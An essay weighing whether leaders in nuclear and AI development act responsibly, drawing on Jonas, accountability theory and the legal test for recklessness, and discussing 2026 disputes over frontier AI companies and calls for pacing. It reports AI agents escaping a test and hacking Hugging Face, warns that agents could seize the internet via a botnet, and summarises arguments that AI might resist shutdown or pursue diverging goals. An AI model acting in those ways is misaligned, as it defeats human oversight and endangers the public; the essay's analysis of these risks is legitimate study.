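# Whether leaders in industry and government act responsibly with the destructive power of new technology

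## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A transformative technology is one that can change the conditions of life for most people. The usual examples are nuclear fission, genetic engineering and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). All three could also kill people on a very large scale, and in each field a fairly small number of people decide what to build and how to use it. Since the 1950s, scientists and philosophers have complained that these people do not act as though they understand the power they hold. The complaint began with the hydrogen bomb and is now directed mostly at the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time.

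"Leaders" here means the people whose decision is enough to start, continue or stop a dangerous programme: heads of companies, heads of government and the few who share their authority. Their destructive potential is the harm their decisions could cause, intended or not. A president with authority to launch nuclear weapons has this potential, and so does the head of a company whose AI system might help a stranger build a pathogen.

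The complaint is that a few leaders now hold more destructive power than anyone before them, and that their conduct does not show adequate awareness of it. People tend to make these two claims together, but either can be true without the other.

Leaders might hold such power and treat it with dread. They might pay for studies that could embarrass them, postpone projects and let inspectors in. The claim about power would then be true and the claim about conduct false. A critic could still say that nobody should have so much power, but that objection would apply whoever held the office. The reverse is also possible. The head of an AI company might carelessly joke about gambling with humanity's survival while selling a product that cannot do much harm, perhaps because the technology is weaker than advertised.

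The two questions also need different evidence. Physics, biology, computing and law determine how much harm a leader could do. We can judge whether the leader's conduct shows awareness by what he or she did when there was a choice. So an argument that AI cannot cause mass death is not evidence that its builders are conscientious, nor is a list of their good deeds evidence that their power is small.

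### From the hydrogen bomb to Bill Joy

The complaint appears almost in its present form in Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), a public appeal that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists signed, and from which the Pugwash movement of scientists grew. Russell had already made the case in "Man's Peril", a BBC broadcast on 23 December 1954. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* recounts the broadcast's history. By then a hydrogen-bomb test at Bikini had dusted a Japanese fishing crew with radioactive fallout. The signatories reported that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima could now be built, and that a war with such bombs might end the human race. They wrote that the public still pictured the loss of cities, and that "even many men in positions of authority" had not realised what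 such a war would involve.

They had two explanations, ignorance and a failure of imagination. As far as they could find, an expert's view of the danger depended only on how much the expert knew, and those who knew most were the gloomiest. They also thought that people who use an abstract word like "mankind" do not picture their own grandchildren dying. A briefing can cure ignorance, but it may do little to help people imagine the danger.

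The appeal is thin evidence about leaders, since it names no official and cites nothing about what any government knew. Its diagnosis is a lack of awareness, but the Pugwash signatories also expected both sides to start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because the side without them would lose. Leaders in that position would build the bombs aware of the danger, so a lack of awareness cannot be the whole problem.

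The German philosopher Günther Anders made the failure of imagination his main subject. In *The Outdatedness of Human Beings* (1956), he called it the Promethean gap. He argued that people can now make things whose effects they cannot picture, do things without being able to feel what they are doing, and know things without their conscience responding. Anders regarded this as a general human shortcoming, which makes it less of a personal vice in any one leader, but he did not accept it as an excuse. In *Burning Conscience* (1961), his exchange of letters with Claude Eatherly, an airman from the unit that bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he wrote that people have a moral task to force their imagination to stretch until it can take in what they are doing.

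Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, extended the worry to genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building materials atom by atom) in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. He had made the core of the argument in an October 1999 talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000). There he pointed out that twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction had often needed large plants, such as those for processing uranium, or rare knowledge and facilities. He expected the new technologies to be small and portable, so that small groups could use them.

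This fear is almost the opposite of the claim about leaders, because Joy saw power spreading to many people instead of concentrating in a few. The two fit together only before a dangerous technology spreads, when a few people may still be able to withhold it; afterwards nobody can. Joy's timing was early, since a 2008 retrospective in *Wired* reported that none of his three fields had reached the level his scenario needed.

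### Why greater reach creates new duties

None of these texts explains in detail why more power should change what a person owes to others. Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, tried to explain this in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979; in English 1984), which grew out of earlier lectures. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) begins with older moral codes, which assumed that people could wrong one another but could not harm the natural world. He quotes a chorus from Sophocles in which men plough the earth and fish the sea without harming either. Under these codes, the effects that mattered were immediate and nearby, and nobody blamed a person for the remote results of an act done carefully and in good faith.

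Jonas argues that modern technology has removed those conditions. Its effects reach far in space and time, many are irreversible, and they accumulate, so later generations act in a situation the first actors never saw. Human action can now destroy the living world and humanity itself. Jonas concludes that because people have power over these things, they are morally responsible for them.

People whose actions have such far-reaching effects therefore have a duty to find out what those effects will be, and can no longer plead ignorance. The further the effects reach, the more effort this duty requires. But the power to act grows faster than the ability to predict, so some ignorance will remain however much anyone studies. Jonas treats that ignorance as itself a reason for restraint.

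Jonas words his imperative in four ways, of which the plainest is "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tests whether a person could will the rule behind an act as a law for everyone without contradiction. Jonas notes that a person can, without contradiction, will that humanity should end, or that people now should be happy in ways that harm people later. Both pass Kant's test, so the duty to keep humanity going needs a separate foundation. Jonas looked for it in nature. He argued that living things have purposes, that having purposes is better than having none, and that human beings, who alone can take responsibility, must preserve what makes responsibility possible. Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, considers this foundation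 the weak point, because Jonas declined to rely on religion and so needed a rational metaphysics, which he did not really succeed in establishing.

This argument also does not by itself support a charge against particular leaders. Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy, and he wrote that what matters is the aggregate, "not the individual doer or deed". Most people's private choices cannot endanger humanity. The argument applies to an individual only if that person's decision can do what Jonas thought only whole societies could do. It can therefore support the claim about conduct only if the claim about power is true.

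### The priority of bad forecasts

The most disputed part of Jonas's ethics is his rule that when one well-grounded forecast predicts disaster and another predicts benefit, a decision-maker should give more weight to the disaster. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, traces the rule to Jonas's views that the stakes are enormous and foresight is poor. The rule ultimately rests on his axiom that nobody may wager the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

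Jonas also thought that people can learn what they value through fear. They recognise what they do not want sooner than what they want, so picturing a ruined future shows them what they value in the present. He called this the "heuristics of fear". He thought this fear has to be cultivated, because the fate of distant descendants does not frighten anyone by itself. He was less concerned about this in the case of nuclear war, where people's ordinary fear for their own lives would mostly be enough. Russell and Anders had thought that people largely lacked even this fear.

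A successful warning under the rule looks like a mistake, because the disaster it predicted doesn't happen. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's answer that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, so it is unjust to mock the "alarmists" afterwards because things turned out well. That is fair, but it also means that when no disaster follows, we can't tell from the outcome whether the warning was a good one.

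The rule does not depend on Jonas's metaphysics. Rendall's workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017) defends it with ordinary reasoning about risk. Rendall imagines a doctor treating moderate acne. Drug A will relieve it, while drug B has a 90 per cent chance of clearing it up and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. Drug B will probably turn out better, but the doctor should still prescribe A. The same reasoning applies to a project that brings a gain *G* if it goes well and a loss *L* if it ends in disaster. If the chance of disaster is *p*, the project's expected value is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*, which is negative when *p* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is a thousand times the gain, a chance of disaster above about one in a thousand is enough reason to reject the project.

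Critics answer that such a rule would forbid too much. The complaint that precaution paralyses is standard, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists it alongside the charges that precaution is unscientific and feeds irrational fear. If human extinction is treated as an infinite loss, the rule forbids any project with even a tiny chance of causing it. But holding back also carries a tiny chance of disaster, so the rule forbids both acting and not acting, and gives no guidance. The philosopher Neil Manson gives the example of a cut in greenhouse gas emissions that causes a depression, which brings militarist regimes to power, which then fight a nuclear war.

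Rendall replies that extinction would be a vast but finite loss, so its probability still matters. For most acts, there is no more reason to fear doing them than to fear not doing them, and Jonas's rule gives no guidance. The rule applies where there is a well-understood path from the act to catastrophe and abstaining is plainly safer. Rendall thinks few cases qualify, among them runaway climate change and thermonuclear war. To keep the number small, he has to narrow Jonas's position, which counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats and forbade risks to the "essence" of humanity as well as to its survival.

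The trimmed rule seems right, but it settles less than Jonas hoped. It counts against building frontier AI only if there is a well-grounded account of how the technology leads to catastrophe and abstaining is the safer of the decision-maker's options. People who run AI companies often accept that there is such an account but dispute that abstaining is safer.

Jonas also doubted that elected governments could protect the future, since the unborn have no vote and no lobby. In the book he considered whether a benign tyranny, even one that deceived its subjects, might have to do it. Some readers took this as support for authoritarian rule, while Dinneen reads the passages as warnings of what will happen if people do not change voluntarily. On either reading, Jonas gives leaders a very heavy duty but does not say who may judge whether they have met it.

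### Responsibility, blame and accountability

Responsibility, in Jonas's sense, is the duty that comes with what one is about to do or allow. Blame is for something a person has already done or failed to do, and it depends on what that person knew, ought to have known and could have done instead. A president has an immense responsibility on the first morning in office, before there is anything to be blamed for, and may still be to blame after retiring, when the responsibility has ended.

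Accountability, by contrast, depends on other people. The most widely used definition comes from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht who wanted to find out whether European Union officials answer to anyone. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a person, a court or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

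Scholars dispute the last condition, and some would drop it. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences separates answering to someone from merely giving them information. For the same reason, he does not count openness alone as accountability. A company that publishes a two-hundred-page safety report is being transparent, but it is accountable for what the report describes only if a specific body can question the company about it, pass judgment and attach consequences to that judgment.

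He counts forced resignation, a veto and public disgrace as consequences, along with fines and prison. An ombudsman who can only expose a wrong can still hold someone accountable if parliament can then act. The obligation to explain may also be one the actor chose to take on, as with a voluntary audit. Almost all leaders face journalists, so by this standard almost all are accountable to someone. It is more useful to ask whether the consequences are large enough to change a decision.

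Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the whole arrangement in Magna Carta, the charter English barons imposed on their king in 1215. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and if he gave none, the barons could use force. Kun draws the lesson, which also applies to AI, that an actor with enough power may refuse to answer.

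*Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. When people use "accountable" as a compliment, they mean the virtue, which is close to a sense of responsibility, a willingness to act openly and fairly. People persistently disagree about the standards for this virtue, whereas a mechanism that makes leaders answer to others either exists or does not. A leader may have the virtue without being subject to such a mechanism, or the reverse.

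### A test in four parts

Awareness of responsibility has to include knowing what one's decision could do, accepting that this creates a duty, acting on that duty and submitting to judgement by others. Each element is a test of a leader's conduct, and a leader may pass some and fail others. The cases below are invented.

1. **Does the leader know the danger?** The head of a firm that makes DNA-printing machines hears from her staff that the new model might be able to produce a lethal virus. She orders no study and later explains that she is not a biologist. She did not know, and she fails, because finding out was her job. The question does not require a leader to share the critics' estimate of the odds. It requires an effort to find out that fits the size of the possible harm.

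2. **Does the leader accept a duty?** A defence minister can recite the expected deaths from a new weapon to the nearest hundred thousand. Asked what follows for him, he says that its use is a matter for the generals. He has the knowledge and treats it as someone else's concern. Public statements are evidence on this question, and the call by AI company heads in September 2026 for pacing, a slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work and outside checks can keep up, belongs here. Such statements are cheap, however, which is why the test has to go on.

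3. **Does the leader act on the duty at some cost?** An AI company head has promised to delay any system that fails a certain safety test. The new system fails it two weeks before a rival's launch. If he delays and loses the contract, observers learn something about him. If he rewrites the test, they learn something else. Cost matters because a precaution that is also good business would have appealed to a leader who cared nothing for safety. It is not proof of wisdom, since people can make expensive gestures that protect nobody. And a leader whom no conflict has yet forced to choose has not failed; there is just no evidence either way.

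4. **Does the leader submit to others' judgement?** A founder holds back a dangerous system for two years and nearly bankrupts the company doing it. She also controls all the voting shares, keeps the safety records locked away and has made sure that her board cannot dismiss her. She has done well on everything else and fails here. Her restraint may be perfectly sincere, but the public has only her word for it, no one could correct her if she were wrong, and whoever inherits the shares will inherit the same freedom.

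## The charge of recklessness

The most serious version of the complaint is that the heads of AI companies know how dangerous their work is and carry on without a good enough reason. Recklessness in this sense means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification. A leader who has never thought about the danger may be careless but is not reckless, so the charge applies most strongly to those who warn about the danger most.

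Critics have directed much of the charge of recklessness at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories object that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, despite its own warnings that people might lose control of such systems and that a small group might gain too much power. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

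Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic is trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals compete on safety too. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

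*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They include Nate Soares, who thinks that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". But they all distrust a company that advertises its caution while seeking a dominant position. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

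Jacob Coxon's charge is more directly about human survival. Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior people play this down in the press but admit their fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", meaning its office chat system.

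Coxon's account of private conversations is hearsay, and he may have spent little time at Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a news report that he joined only in July 2026. His account is credible mainly because colleagues who stayed confirmed it. The most senior was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance above ten per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one.

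### The argument

Put together, the critics' case has four premises:

1. The AI systems that these companies are trying to build have a substantial chance of killing everyone.
2. The companies' leaders know this.
3. They are pressing ahead without a method of keeping such systems under control.
4. Nothing they hope to gain justifies the risk, because safer courses exist and the people at risk never agreed to it.

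If all four are true, the leaders are reckless. Coxon and Hubinger assert in a few short posts that the danger is real, but hardly argue for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued for it at length in *Human Compatible* (2019). Engineers usually build an AI system to pursue a fixed objective. If that objective leaves out something people care about, the system may sacrifice it, and a more capable system will do so more thoroughly. The system also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

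Russell thinks machines could be safe if they were uncertain about what people want and deferred to them. He considers the companies reckless because they are building ever more capable systems before anyone has worked out how to build such machines. He has compared their conduct to playing "Russian roulette" with every person on earth, and in February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that governments which allow it are failing in their duty.

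Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the odds are far worse than Hubinger does. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that companies grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs improve, and nobody chooses the goals that result. Those goals may match the trainers' wishes during training but diverge from them once the system has far more power and new options. In the book's account, a superintelligence would use the world's resources for its own goals, and people would die as a side effect. Engineers could not learn from the first failure, as they usually do, because nobody would survive it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban work on superintelligence worldwide.

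A leader can be reckless without being nearly certain that disaster will follow. Someone who fires a ten-chamber revolver at a stranger, believing that it holds one bullet, is reckless whether it holds one or nine.

### The legal test

The critics are making a moral charge, but criminal lawyers have had to define recklessness precisely. The best-known American definition is in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. Under the Code, a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" acts recklessly if doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

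There is strong evidence that leaders are aware of the risk. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an earlier Center for AI Safety statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* describes an interview in which OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged that AI might escape human control. These statements matter more than Hubinger's because Hubinger does not run a company. Anthropic's share prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports, but lawyers routinely list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

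Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that some sceptics suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. If the sceptics were right, the leaders would be dishonest but not reckless, because they would not believe in the risk.

The Code treats a person who should have noticed a risk but did not as negligent. Coxon's contrast between the two companies roughly matches the Code's distinction, with many people at OpenAI negligent and those at Anthropic reckless. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is an exception. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The distinction also means, awkwardly, that a leader who avoids learning about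 a danger faces the lesser charge.

The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk. Jurors have to consider its nature as well as its degree, so a small chance of an enormous harm can be enough, and a ten per cent chance of universal death plainly is. But it is less clear that any leader has taken that risk yet. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about successors that improve themselves. A leader could promise to stop before building such a successor.

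The critics answer that racing makes it less likely that anyone will stop in time. Anthropic's own August safety report gives them some support. The company still reported a low risk that AI would conduct research leading to catastrophe, but it was less confident than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". The legal test fits worst here, though, because a court judges what a defendant has already done, and the most dangerous part of the course of action the critics object to lies ahead.

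Hawaii's *Commentary on §702-206* illustrates what counts as "unjustifiable" by quoting an example from the Model Penal Code's reporter. A surgeon who performs an operation that will very probably kill the patient is not reckless if the surgeon reasonably thinks the patient has no safer chance. AI leaders who argue that someone less careful would build the technology anyway are claiming to be in the surgeon's position. Coxon in effect accepts this standard but doubts that they meet it. He wrote that rushing to solve alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". The AI leaders' position also differs from that of the surgeon, whose patient is already in mortal danger and has normally agreed to the operation.

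It is also hard to say what would count as a gross deviation. Compared with other heads of AI companies, nobody deviates much, since they are all racing. The reporter admitted that no wording could settle the matter and that "the jury must evaluate the conduct and determine whether it should be condemned". A juror might reasonably look at the risks that other dangerous industries accept.

### Accepted limits on risk

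A ten per cent chance over ten years, spread evenly, is about one per cent a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has discussed much lower figures for reactors. *SECY-89-102* (Chilk, 1990), a memorandum recording the Commission's decisions, restates a proposed guideline that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below one in a million per year of reactor operation. It also gives a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core, which need not harm anyone outside the plant.

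| Event | Chance per year | How many times greater Hubinger's figure is |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone (ten per cent over a decade) | about 1 in 95 | – |
| Core damage at one reactor | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 |
| Large release from one reactor | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Large release from any of about 95 US power reactors | about 1 in 10,500 | about 110 |

The ratio of 10,000 is correct, but it compares Hubinger's estimate, which covers AI from every company, with the figure for a single reactor. It is fairer to use the combined figure for all reactors, which lowers the ratio to about 110.

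The one-in-a-million figure was also never a legal limit. The Commission offered it for further study, and according to the 1990 memorandum, such calculations were too uncertain to use as licensing standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) later recorded that its staff had run into problems developing the guideline. Nuclear regulators considered the figure a reasonable aim, but reactor operators did not have to prove that they met it.

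The size of the harm, however, strongly supports the charge. In 1976 the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed the same one-in-a-million figure for an accident about as deadly as the crash of a mid-sized airliner, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. If such a crash kills 150 people, that figure allows about one expected death every seventy years across all US reactors. A one per cent yearly chance of killing everyone amounts to more than 80 million expected deaths a year. In 1980 the committee also suggested that a single accident causing many early deaths should count for more than many small accidents causing the same total.

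### The fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere

Physicists faced a question of this kind in 1942. Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb research based in Chicago. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton years later and reported in a 1959 magazine article that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hubinger's ten per cent is about 33,000 times that threshold.

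The evidence for the number in this often repeated story is weak, since it rests on an article Buck published seventeen years after the event. Compton gave no such figure in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), where he wrote that the bombs must never be made without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who worked on the original calculations, rejected Buck's version in 1976 and said that the reaction had been impossible. In a Los Alamos report of 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the heated air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, though they recommended further work.

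The memoir is better evidence than the magazine article. It also describes a stricter standard, because Compton wanted an assurance that the disaster could not happen. The physicists could at least try to provide one, since they knew which reaction they feared and could compare the energy it would release with the energy it would lose. Nobody can do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

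### Objections and replies

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold objects to Hubinger's number. He agrees that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them, but points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists arguing about COVID had earlier outbreaks to study, whereas Hubinger had only his own judgement. Gold thinks the public will mistake a personal belief for an expert measurement.

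He is right about the number, and every ratio in the table is as uncertain as the estimate behind it. This uncertainty weakens the charge of recklessness less, because the charge depends on what leaders believe when they act. A leader who sincerely believes that the risk is ten per cent cannot excuse going ahead by saying that the belief lacks data. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the yearly risk would still be about the same as the allowance for all US reactors.

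Because of the uncertainty, Russell argues that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. Early nuclear regulators took a similar approach. Before 1975 they had no method for calculating the overall risk from a reactor, so they made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and relied on containment and isolation to protect the public.

Another objection is that the critics count the possible deaths and leave out the benefits. By contrast, when the nuclear regulators' advisory committee proposed limits on cancer deaths from nuclear power in 1980, it compared them with the 10 to 200 deaths it expected from the pollution of a coal plant producing the same amount of electricity. A fair judgement of AI would also have to count the people who will die of diseases that it might cure.

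If the only choice were between building superintelligence and never building it, a ten per cent risk of extinction would be worth taking when the gain from success was more than a ninth of the loss from extinction. But most critics who want a pause are asking for delay, and it is easier to put an upper limit on the harm from delay. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even on the very generous assumption that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. The benefits therefore cannot justify haste unless an extra year would add very little safety, which is possible if the companies or countries that keep going are the careless ones.

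Russell and Coxon also object that a few companies are making this choice for everyone. Defenders of rapid development can answer that the public has not consented to a pause either. A patient with an incurable disease might gladly accept the gamble, and a pause would take away that chance. But the two choices differ because people can end a pause if they come to regret it, and they cannot undo extinction. Neither choice could have everyone's consent, so the objection supports a narrower claim, close to Coxon's, that a public body should make such decisions because it can hear from both the patient and the people who would rather wait.

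Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, think it is a mistake to hold the leaders' warnings against them. They would rather help solve the problem the leaders describe. One practical reason is that leaders who see their own warnings used as evidence of guilt may stop giving them. But a leader's candour does not reduce the danger to anyone else, and Umoh argues that at some point a warning has to change what the company does.

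## The leaders' defence of taking part

Leaders who accept that AI could kill everyone usually defend building it by claiming the world would be in more danger if they stayed out. Amodei made this case in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He has a personal reason to care, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He argues that not building AI either deprives humanity of such benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But, like the critics, he calls building it too fast "reckless". Anthropic therefore looked for a middle way, which is to get AI companies to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

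Anthropic explained the worry about authoritarian powers in *2028*, a policy statement from May 2026. The company expects that governments such as China's will soon be able to use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and thinks AI may also change the balance of power among nations.

Both losses would occur only if nearly every company in the democracies stayed out. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still be building AI, people would still get most of the benefits, and China would not be in the lead. Anthropic has said something similar about pausing. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else. The first two claims are reasons for democracies to build AI, but not for any particular company to do it. Anthropic's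 own case therefore rests almost entirely on the claim that a careful company makes the others more careful.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how he expects Anthropic to influence its rivals. They can copy the safety methods it publishes, and good practices attract good staff. When someone joins because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also argues that developers can change the odds of disaster from AI, and that with the right choices they can make the risks very small.

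### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

In the September essay, Amodei also says he no longer thinks investing heavily in safety is enough. He now believes that pacing is needed as well, and gives two reasons.

The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, if at all.

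His other reason is that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Other companies, including Anthropic, had already had milder incidents, and he wants every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

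The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had already called for a pause of at least six months in an open letter in March 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

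This is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but legislators could also have used the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes completely. A pause in 2023 would have given it a head start. He answers in the same essay that nobody then knew what form the dangers would take, so early laws would probably have missed them. Anthropic therefore asked only that companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. He now wants compulsory testing, with a government power to block unsafe models, as there is for aircraft. He may well be right that politicians would have wasted the extra time, since few of them believed in the danger, but this is a weaker claim than saying there was no use for it.

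Amodei's plan for pacing has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside experts lasting access, close to that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.
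2. **Coordination within democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful agreements between competitors would be legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with those that suit everybody, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

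*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones. If they slow down any more, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

### The other companies' replies

Three rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Musk had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause but had not joined the industry's later calls to slow down. That evening Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

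Only Altman added a promise, which was that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He made it in a post agreeing on the need for pacing, which Wheatley (2026) reproduces in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Altman had been moving toward this position since the summer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes his remark after the Hugging Face incident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepares. In an interview released on the same day as Amodei's essay, he also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

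Altman's promise is the best evidence that the race to the top exists. Within three hours of Anthropic announcing a safety practice, its main competitor had publicly agreed to match it. But other pressures also influenced him. Congress was discussing a crackdown, and Berkowitz notes that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid one on somebody else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

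Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar complaint from the other side of politics. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but notes that all the proposals benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that embedded evaluators can do much without government backing. Altman did put off a share sale and gave safety as the reason, which is awkward for Anthropic because its founders left his company over safety. It is hard to know how much weight to give this contrast, because a company can have several reasons for staying private.

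### Pachocki's version of the defence

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind* six days before Amodei's essay. He writes that OpenAI realised around 2017 that AI keeps improving as developers use more computing power. By his account, the company then sought much more computing power than it had planned, because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence how the technology turned out. This is close to Amodei's reasoning, though Pachocki says less about setting an example for others.

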